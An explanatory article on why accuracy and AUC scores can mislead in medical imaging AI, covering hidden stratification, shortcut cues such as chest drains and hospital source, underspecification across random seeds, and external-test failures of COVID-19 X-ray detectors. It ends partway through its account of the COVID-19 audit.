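# Why accuracy is not enough in medical imaging AI: knowing what a deep network has learned

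## What does a test score say about a medical imaging model, and what does it leave out?

Medical imaging AI is software that finds, measures or ranks signs of disease in images of the body, such as chest X-rays, CT scans, photographs of the retina or skin, and microscope images of tissue. Most of it now consists of deep neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Developers give a network many images with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's output matches those answers most of the time. Developers don't give the network a description of what a tumour or a broken hip looks like.

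Developers can measure how often a deep network is right without knowing which features of the image it uses. Their main evidence is usually a test score, which measures how well the network does on images that were not used to train it. A good score shows that the network has learned something, but the network may still miss the patients in most danger or respond to something other than disease.

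### Training and testing

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Much of the research on neural networks that detect it uses ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image carries labels for 14 chest conditions. Software extracted those labels from radiologists' written reports, so some are wrong. During training, the network converts each image into a number between 0 and 1. The training procedure computes the error between that number and the label (1 for pneumothorax, 0 for none), then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times, until the average error stops falling.

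A network with enough weights can partly memorise its training images, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it handles new ones. Developers therefore test it on images held back from training. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024), for example, used one X-ray per patient and put 60% of the images into a training set, 10% into a validation set, which developers usually use to compare settings, and 30% into a test set, used only to measure how often the model is right. Researchers who keep several images per patient have to split them by patient, as *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) did. Otherwise, images of the same chest end up in both the training and test sets, and the score comes out too high.

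According to D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a test on randomly held-out images measures a model's average expected performance on future images from the same source as the training data. It doesn't show how well the model will perform for any particular group of patients, or once the source changes. An internal test uses new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while an external test uses images from other hospitals. External tests are less common. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models (large networks trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks) to medical images, and could confirm an independent external test in 173 of them, or 24.5%.

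### What the usual measures measure

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Both depend on a threshold that someone chooses, which sets how high the model's output must be to count as positive. With a lower threshold, the model catches more disease but also raises more false alarms.

Researchers mostly report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", to compare models without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

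A doctor looking at a positive result wants a different number, the chance that this patient has the disease. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is among the people scanned:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A model can have the same sensitivity, specificity and AUC in two hospitals, but a smaller share of its positive results will be correct where the disease is rarer. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. In a hospital with a prevalence of 10%, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The model flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of its positive results are correct. In a hospital with a prevalence of 1%, 10 of 1,000 patients are ill. The model flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so only 9 of its 108 positive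 results are correct, or about 8%.

Real detectors have this problem too. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes a model with a specificity of 0.97, better than in the example above. The paper puts the model's positive predictive value at 12.5% when prevalence is 1%, which means a radiologist opens about eight flagged images for every real case. The developers considered that acceptable for moving urgent images up an overnight queue, but said the tool was no substitute for a radiologist's reading.

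A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% probability of disease turn out to have it. AUC can't detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, and halving every score leaves it unchanged. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found that two models, MedCLIP and CheXzero, gave probabilities consistently close to 0.5 but still reached acceptable AUCs, because the tiny differences between scores mostly ranked cases with the disease above those without it. A doctor could do little with any one of those probabilities. Only 10 of the 705 studies in the review by Phuntsho and colleagues reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

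### Averages over unlike patients

A single label usually covers several kinds of case. "Hip fracture", for example, includes both bones in pieces and barely visible cracks. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named the presence of unlabelled subgroups in a dataset "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In their hip-fracture example, a network with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 they call cervical. The AUCs for those groups did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, and the gap appeared only in the sensitivities at the threshold in use.

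Easy cases can also raise an average score. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* examines software that checks whether a tube in the patient's body is in the right place. Many X-rays contain no tube, and the software recognises this correctly. Each of these images raises the overall score without showing how well the software judges a tube's position, which is what a doctor would want to know.

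The usual remedy is to break results down by age, sex or race, which finds some problems. This works only for recorded attributes, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out, and hospital databases rarely record how subtle a finding is.

### Shortcuts and the chest drain

A test score also does not identify which cue in the image produced the answer. A confounder is a factor linked to both the image's appearance and the diagnosis, such as the hospital or the scanner. If one hospital treats sicker patients and its scanner leaves a recognisable texture, the texture predicts disease. A shortcut is a cue that the model uses and that predicts the label in the training data, but is not the disease sign the model is meant to detect. The definition requires that the model use the cue because many cues in an image do not affect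 the prediction.

Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, give the example of a text label on the image. A network that relies on the label does well when label and disease occur together, and fails badly when they don't. An internal test will usually miss this because the two also occur together in the test images. Well-known cases of this problem include pneumonia detectors tested across hospitals and COVID-19 detectors, but the clearest involves the treatment for a collapsed lung.

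That treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In a 2020 study, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a reproduction of CheXNet, a network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The lead author, also a radiologist, then marked each pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and the team scored the network separately on the two groups.

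| | All | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity at 50% specificity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | not given | 0.90 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall score of 0.87 mostly reflected how well the model did on treated patients. Those patients are at almost no further risk from the condition, because a doctor has already found it. The model did worst on untreated patients, for whom a detector would be useful because the condition can kill them, and the overall score alone didn't reveal this.

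The team also tried to find the problem without a radiologist, using a simple clustering algorithm to sort the pneumothorax images by the network's internal values. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. The same method failed to separate the relevant subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, so it can't replace human review.

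We can't tell from the AUCs alone how much of the gap comes from the network using the drain. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too, so a network that ignored drains might still do worse on those patients. The authors raised this possibility.

Olesen and colleagues later provided better evidence. They trained a different network on ChestX-ray14 and on CheXpert, another public collection, and found that it was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, both in patients who had the condition and in patients who did not. The difficulty of detecting small pneumothoraces can't explain the effect in patients without the condition. Drains also accounted for most of a gap in the model's performance between men and women. In CheXpert, the gap was significant (p < 0.001) with the natural distribution of drains, but no longer significant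 (p > 0.1) once the researchers equalised the share of drains between the sexes.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately made the link between drains and pneumothorax strong. In their training data, three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with one quarter of the other cases. The resulting network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease agreed, and 0.226 where they disagreed. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the network usually ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain. The test set held only 100 images, so the exact values are rough, but 0.226 is too low for sampling error to explain the failure.

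The size of the effect varies a lot between models. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet on outside data and found that it performed poorly on pneumothorax without tubes and notably better as the proportion of patients with tubes rose. Sourget and colleagues tested six newer models trained on X-rays paired with text, and five of them did better on images with drains. Pedersen and colleagues, who trained a small classifier on top of MedCLIP's image network, measured a much smaller difference, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. However, their drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from another network, and of five images they checked by eye, three showed a drain but had been labelled as having none. The share of pneumothorax cases with drains in ChestX-ray14 is also uncertain. Olesen and colleagues, using other annotators'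 labels, found drains in fewer than half of the pneumothorax cases they sampled, well below the 80% in the 2020 test set.

Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, reported a counterexample in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021). They compared a commercial chest X-ray model's pneumothorax results across subgroups, including patients with and without a drain. The model, which covers up to 124 findings, had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax, and its result was not statistically inferior in any subgroup to its result on the whole test set. The researchers treated an AUC difference above 0.05 as clinically significant, so a small gap would not have counted, but one like the 0.17 gap in the 2020 study would have. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded images with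 drains and still reported AUCs above 0.94. A network can evidently learn the disease sign if it has suitable training data, but an overall AUC of about 0.9 doesn't show whether it has done so.

### Equal scores, different networks

Shortcuts like the drain come from the training data, but two networks trained on the same data in the same way often have different faults, as D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, showed in 2020. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out images. Which of these networks it returns is more or less arbitrary. Training usually begins from random values for some of the weights, and a number called the random seed determines those values. Developers choose the seed for convenience, but it may strongly affect how the network handles an unfamiliar kind of image, even though it barely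 changes the test score.

The paper's simplest example comes from epidemiology, not imaging. In the first weeks of an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only that difference, not β or D separately. A β of 0.5 with a D of 4 gives 0.25, and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of 10. Both pairs fit the early data perfectly but lead to different epidemics. In the paper's simulation, two such fits predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. More data from the same early weeks would not have helped to choose between them.

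The team trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The networks differed only in the random starting values of the last stage of training. The team then tested all ten on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera's sample was smaller (287 images against 3,712), which would add some variation by itself, but the difference remained when the team checked for this (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras, which gave no reason to prefer either one, but their calibration differed clearly on the fifth.

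A second experiment compared the accuracy of ten networks that classify skin conditions across skin types. Their accuracy varied more from network to network on some skin types than overall. To see whether chance could explain this, the team shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation again. Chance could explain the variation for three of the four types they checked. For type IV, one of the darker types on the Fitzpatrick scale, chance looked like a less likely explanation (p = 0.03). The team called the result exploratory, which seems right, because one p-value of 0.03 among four is weak evidence. The retinal result is firmer, although it is based on a single new camera.

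Other researchers have since found the same thing in other ways. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, start from the observation that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so a patient's result could depend on which training run produced the model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes variation between random seeds when estimating how often a claim that one medical imaging model beats another is false.

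*Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) examines software that looks for flaws in tissue slides. The software's overall score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed stable across random seeds even though those two components moved in opposite directions. One version's false alarm rate on clean slides appeared to be about 0.020 lower than another's, and the usual test for sampling error supported the difference. But changing only the random seed moved the same rate by about 0.013. As a rule of thumb, the study proposes not reporting differences smaller than roughly twice the standard deviation across seeds.

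## How can a network score well without learning the disease?

Training favours any cue that lowers the error, whether or not the cue is medical. If patients imaged on one scanner are ill more often than other patients, the network will tend to learn to recognise that scanner, especially if the scanner is easier to recognise than the disease.

### How training selects a cue

Many medical classifiers measure error with cross-entropy. The penalty for each image is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.11 for a confident correct answer (p = 0.9) and 2.30 for a confident wrong one (p = 0.1).

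Suppose a training set holds 154,516 chest X-rays from two hospitals, and 10.3% of them have the label "pneumonia". A network that can read nothing in the images does best by giving each one a probability of 10.3%, for an average penalty of 0.331. But suppose the rate is 34.2% in one hospital, with 42,396 images, and 1.2% in the other, with 112,120. A network that can tell the hospitals apart can give each image its own hospital's rate. The average penalty falls to 0.224, about a third lower, and the network still knows nothing about anyone's lungs. (The counts are real, and come from the pneumonia study described below.)

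Cues also differ in how hard they are to learn. A metal letter in the corner of an X-ray looks much the same every time, while pneumonia varies in size, place and density. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, suggest that networks exploit easily extracted features that correlate with the label. When they made such a feature correlate perfectly with the diagnosis, the network often predicted the feature instead of the disease. Boland and colleagues found that shortcut learning also depends, though not in a simple way, on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

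An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues shows that a network can fail to learn signs of a disease that it could have learned. They used X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and trained networks to recognise heart failure. They skewed the training data so that heart failure was unusually common among patients aged 63 or over, then tested on patients without that skew. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77). The team then trained a second network to recognise pneumonia, using data with no age skew, froze every layer except the last, and trained only that last layer on the same skewed heart-failure data. This network reached 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The intervals are wide and overlap slightly, and the pneumonia labels gave the second network some extra information. Still, the X-rays evidently contained enough signs of heart failure to allow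 a much better score than ordinary training produced.

Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and so does poorly on a held-out test. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* that a shortcut is a real but superficial pattern in the data, so it usually recurs in the internal test set.

### Pneumonia at two hospitals

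The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

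The team trained the CheXNet design on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They held out 20% of the patients from those two systems for internal testing and used the Indiana images only for external testing. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
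| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on the pooled internal test. But compared with the networks trained on each system alone, it ranked patients about as well within Mount Sinai (0.805 against 0.802) and slightly worse within NIH (0.733 against 0.750). Its high pooled score therefore can't come from recognising pneumonia better.

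Zech and colleagues checked how far the hospital alone would go. They scored every patient by the pneumonia rate of his or her hospital system, ignored the image completely, and got an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. The counts in their full dataset explain why. A score with only two values works like a simple test in which "Mount Sinai" is the positive result:

sensitivity = 14,515 / (14,515 + 1,353) = 0.915

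false-alarm rate = 27,881 / (27,881 + 110,767) = 0.201

AUC = (1 + sensitivity − false-alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857

The formula follows from the definition of AUC, which compares randomly drawn pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of such pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so ranking by hospital puts them in the right order. In 25%, both come from the same system and tie, which counts as half. In the remaining 2%, the order is wrong. The AUC is the first share plus half the second, which is 0.857 when calculated from unrounded figures. The published 0.861 differs slightly because it covers only the test images.

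The same pairs help to explain the network's overall AUC of 0.931. Only about a quarter of them compare patients from the same hospital system, and on those the network's AUC was 0.805 or 0.733, depending on the system. Most of the pairs compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have scored the Mount Sinai patient higher in nearly all of those.

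In Indiana the network scored 0.815, significantly below its 0.931 on the internal test (p = 0.001). Both single-system networks scored lower there, so training on both systems may have helped. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) and it's hard to say more. Even so, a hospital that relied on the internal test would have greatly overestimated the network's performance.

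These results don't show by themselves that the network used the hospital as a cue. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so those patients may have looked sicker. To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the systems changed. The second column below gives the result of the formula above for each split.

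| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone (calculated) | Network's AUC, internal test | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two hospital systems had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test (p = 0.88). When the rates differed, its internal AUC rose, whichever system had more pneumonia, and it did significantly worse in Indiana than on the internal test. This means that the network had learned which system had more pneumonia and scored that system's images higher. If it had scored one system's images higher for another reason, such as their brightness, the AUC would have risen when that system had more pneumonia and fallen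 when it had less.

The drop in the Indiana scores, whose confidence intervals overlap, is weaker evidence than the rise in the internal scores. The internal rise is large, and the study's design leaves few other explanations for it.

### Encoding and reliance

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital each image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, over 99.9% in both cases. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were a strong clue, but the network could also identify the source without them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

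That experiment shows that the images contain the information, but not that a network trained to detect pneumonia keeps it or that the network's predictions depend on it. A network encodes a cue if someone can read the cue from its internal values, and relies on the cue if changing the cue changes the prediction.

A network can encode information without relying on it. The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies each internal value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one value rises with fluid in the lungs and another rises when the image comes from Mount Sinai. If the last layer gives the Mount Sinai value a weight of zero, a researcher can still identify the hospital from the internal values, but the Mount Sinai value doesn't affect the answer.

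Researchers usually test whether a network encodes a cue by training a simple classifier to predict the cue from the network's internal values. The most direct test of whether the network relies on the cue is to change only the cue in the image and see whether the output changes. When researchers can't edit the cue cleanly, they compare cases where the cue and the disease agree with cases where they conflict.

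Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, measured both. They trained a breast-cancer model on 120,112 American exams and 16,693 British ones. Of the screening exams, 0.9% of the American ones and 31.4% of the British ones showed cancer, because the British collection deliberately included many cancers. A simple classifier could predict the country from the model's internal values with an AUC of 0.872. The cancer model's AUC was 0.367 higher for separating British cancers from American healthy exams than for separating American cancers from British healthy exams.

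The team then retrained the model, drawing cancers and healthy exams equally from the two countries. The AUC for reading out the country fell to 0.692, and the gap between agreeing and conflicting cases fell to 0.092. Cancer detection improved in both countries, from 0.838 to 0.861 in the American exams and from 0.892 to 0.918 in the British ones, but the pooled score fell from 0.945 to 0.920. A developer choosing by the pooled score would have kept the model that did worse in each country. The American improvement rests on only 102 cancers and is within the margin of error.

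Removing one cue can make another easier to detect. After Tsue and colleagues balanced the countries, the scanner model became easier to read from the internal values, with the AUC rising from 0.669 to 0.723. They inferred that the final version of their model used scanner information because that information could be read out, but this is not enough evidence, for the reason given above. Their better evidence is that this version did worse when scanner and disease conflicted, by 0.083 in the American exams and 0.102 in the British ones. However, the exams with and without this conflict came from different patients, some of whom may have had cancers that were harder to see.

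### Where the cues come from

A cue can enter an image when a machine takes it, when staff handle it, when a doctor treats the patient, or when researchers assemble the dataset. Knowing the stage makes the cue easier to find, because each stage leaves different traces.

Acquisition covers the scanner, its settings and the processing of the file, all of which can leave traces in an image. Brandon Hill and colleagues (2024) showed how much a network can do with such traces by training networks on a task that should be impossible, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUCs of 0.73 for beer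 and 0.63 for beans. The networks could also predict the year in which an X-ray was taken.

The researchers traced much of this to differences in equipment and between clinical sites, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. When they tried to remove those differences, the networks picked up other patterns and the accuracy fell only a little. Some of the signal may also come from the patients' bodies. Jabbour and colleagues could predict sex, age and body mass index from chest X-rays with AUCs of at least 0.90. If knee X-rays contain similar information, a network could make a fair guess about beer drinking from a patient's sex or build. Neither explanation makes a knee X-ray a medical test for beer drinking. Hill and colleagues wrote that a model's ability to learn such variables "merely establishes potential" and doesn't prove that a model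 trained for another task uses them, Health Imaging reports.

Clinical staff add marks to images for good reasons. In mammography, small labels record which breast the image shows and from which angle. Tsue and colleagues erased the breast from every image and trained a network to predict cancer from the labels alone. It reached an AUC of 0.691 (0.644 to 0.736) on the American exams and 0.542 (0.514 to 0.572), barely above chance, on the British ones.

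Tsue and colleagues explain the American result by the absence of labels, since 2.6% of the unlabelled training images showed cancer, against 1.2% of the labelled ones. This probably explains only part of the result. If "no label" is the positive result, the two-value formula gives an AUC of only about 0.59 for the American test images. The comparison is rough because that count includes diagnostic exams as well as screening exams, but the network may also have used the style or position of the labels. The experiment doesn't show how much a network would rely on the labels if it could see the breast. Tsue and colleagues removed everything outside the breast from all their later training images.

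Dermatologists often draw on the skin beside a lesion they find suspicious, so the ink reflects their judgement. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) studied how markings in gentian violet, a common surgical ink, affected a melanoma network approved as a medical device in Europe. They tested it on three image sets of 130 lesions each. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) reports that the markings raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, so it flagged more harmless moles as cancer.

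In a follow-up, Winkler, Sies and colleagues did the same with scale bars, the small printed rulers that show a lesion's size. Without them, the network's AUC was 0.953. Adding scale bars made no significant difference to its sensitivity, but four of the designs cut its specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flagged every harmless mole. Adding a scale bar doesn't change the lesion, so this is direct evidence that the network relied on them.

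Whether surgical ink matters depends on which lesions are in the dataset. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* did not exclude images with surgical markings. The authors thought the markings were probably less of a problem there because every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal. The dataset had no harmless moles for the markings to distinguish from cancers. The authors noted that doctors might still have outlined the thicker melanomas more often.

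Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in ultrasound segmentation, the task of drawing an organ's outline, even though an outline has to follow the organ's edges. They used 3,775 images from the third trimester of pregnancy, many with text and calipers, the small crosses an operator places to take measurements. The usual measure of an outline is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 100%. When the team digitally erased the text and calipers from the test images, the network's average score fell from 77.0% to 70.9% for the fetal head, from 82.1% to 78.9% for the abdomen, from 93.8% to 91.8% for the femur, and from 76.3% to 71.8% for the mother's cervix.

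Erasing marks can damage an image, which might account for part of the fall. The team's second test avoids this problem by using 110 recordings of real examinations in which the operator froze the picture and then added the text and calipers. The ultrasound image stayed the same, but the network's outline shifted as the marks appeared. For the cervix, the outlines before and after had a Dice score of only 82.4% with each other. The outlines from a network trained on images without marks changed much less, with a score of 97.0%. This matters in practice because an operator who wants help during a live scan hasn't placed any calipers yet.

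Workflow can also create a confounder inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's files were stored with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

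The clearest treatment cue is the chest drain discussed in the previous section. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern with different data and annotators. The AUC was 0.85 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without.

Combining datasets can create a cue that didn't exist in any hospital. Pooling ordinary American screening exams with a British collection that had a high proportion of cancers made an image's country of origin predict cancer. Labelling rules can have a similar effect. Zech and colleagues' software labelled a Mount Sinai image positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. The other labels followed a stricter standard, so part of the gap in pneumonia rates may come from the labels rather than the patients.

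Lin and colleagues describe a less obvious case, caused by the dataset and the network's design together. Photographs of skin lesions usually have the lesion in the middle, and in a standard skin dataset, pixels near the edge almost never belong to a lesion. Many networks add a border of zeros around each image to keep the output the same size as the input, and this border lets the network detect when a pixel is near the edge. A network trained on the dataset learned to treat the edge as healthy skin and failed on lesions there. The team then cut each training photograph into quarters and used one at random, so that lesions appeared anywhere in the frame, and the problem disappeared.

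### When a cue other than disease is worth using

Doctors also use information that isn't a sign of disease. A patient's age changes how a doctor reads a faint shadow on an X-ray, and it seems odd to forbid a network from using age too. Jabbour and colleagues accept this point, noting that older adults are generally at greater risk of pneumonia, so learning to use age may improve a network.

Even knowing which hospital an X-ray came from can legitimately help a model estimate the chance of pneumonia. Suppose a finding on an X-ray is ten times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, a patient with that finding has an 84% chance of pneumonia. At NIH's rate of 1.2%, the chance is only 11%. A model that ignored this difference would give badly calibrated probabilities for at least one hospital. Unlike age, though, the hospital can't help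 decide which of two Mount Sinai patients should see a doctor sooner, because it is the same for both.

So the value of a cue depends partly on whether its link with the disease will hold where the model is used. In Jabbour and colleagues' heart-failure experiment, the link with age did not hold because the training data exaggerated it. The link with the hospital where an image was taken stops holding as soon as the model moves to a third hospital or the mix of patients changes.

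Even a stable link between a cue and a disease isn't enough. *ShortKit-ML*, a paper on software for detecting shortcuts, defines shortcuts as signals that are unstable when the data change, and gives the chest drain as an example. But doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so that link may be quite stable. Zech and colleagues noted in 2018 that a model that exploits common medical practice might do well in new hospitals and still be of little use. For such cues, timing matters more than stability. Age is known before anyone suspects a disease, but a drain, a ring of ink or a pair of calipers appears after a doctor has found or suspected something, or has already chosen what to measure. A model that depends on these later cues will do worst for the patients no one has examined yet.

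A developer can check how much a model adds by scoring it among patients who share the cue, for example within one hospital or one ten-year age band. If the AUC there drops to about 0.5, the model has learned only the cue, which the doctor usually knows already. The developer can also compute the score that the cue would achieve alone, as Zech and colleagues did. Their pneumonia network beat the hospital-only score of 0.861, and its AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospital systems show that it had learned something about pneumonia, though much less than its overall AUC of 0.931 suggested.

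These checks only work if someone has thought of the cue and recorded it. Tsue and colleagues list this among the limits of their own methods, which work for labelled categories such as the scanner model. A network may use a cue that nobody has labelled or one that varies continuously. Some known cues are also hard to classify. A portable X-ray often means the patient was too ill to be moved. This is real information about the patient's condition, but it comes from a decision hospital staff have already made.

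## Does testing at another hospital reveal the problem?

Testing at another hospital often reveals the problem. If a network relies on a cue found only at the hospitals that supplied its training data, such as a style of marker, its score falls when researchers test it elsewhere. But a cue that both hospitals share won't lower the score, and a score can also fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

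The drop in performance at other hospitals varies widely. In three of five comparisons by Zech and colleagues, networks did significantly worse outside the hospitals they were trained on. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review that found only six eligible studies, includes some much smaller drops. The AUC of a model that distinguishes COVID-19, influenza and normal chest CT scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and that of a commercial prostate cancer detector fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Early detectors of COVID-19 on chest X-rays did far worse, and one team found the cause.

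### The COVID-19 audit

In 2020, many research groups reported that deep networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way and tested them on images from other hospitals (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021).

The disease was new and images of it were scarce, so developers had often taken positive images from one source and negative images from another. The team copied this practice in Dataset I. Its negative images were the 112,120 X-rays of ChestX-ray14, all from one American hospital. Its positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. Almost any consistent difference between the two sources, such as a difference in cropping, therefore also separated positive images from negative ones.

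In a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding". A network can learn to recognise the datasets without learning to recognise any disease. The usual corrections, which train a network to ignore where an image came from, also fail, because in this case a network that ignored the source would have to ignore the diagnosis as well.

Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Its negative images were 96,270 X-rays from PadChest, a collection from one hospital in Spain's Valencia region, and its positive images were 1,596 X-rays from BIMCV-COVID-19+, which covers several hospitals in the same region. The same research team published both collections, but the images came from different periods.

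The October 2020 preprint by DeGrave and colleagues gives these AUCs, with the standard deviation across repeated training runs:

| Trained on | Internal test | Test on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 ± 0.006 | 0.76 ± 0.04 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 ± 0.003 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. The networks' advantage over guessing fell by about half for those trained on Dataset I, from 0.492 to 0.26, and by about 60% for those trained on Dataset II. The team had expected Dataset II to be less prone to shortcuts because all its images came from one region.

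According to DeGrave, hospitals probably rarely or never used such models to diagnose patients, because they had laboratory tests for COVID-19. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear from the Allen School article whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

### From a lower score to a cause

The low external scores suggested shortcuts but didn't prove them, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. To check whether the network had so many weights that it picked up irrelevant detail, they tried two simpler models, one of them little more than a weighted sum of ready-made image features. Both showed the same gap. Training the network to predict COVID-19 alone, instead of 15 conditions at once, didn't help either. The team audited hundreds of models in all, and Janizek told Physics World that network design mattered little, while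 changes to the data mattered a lot.

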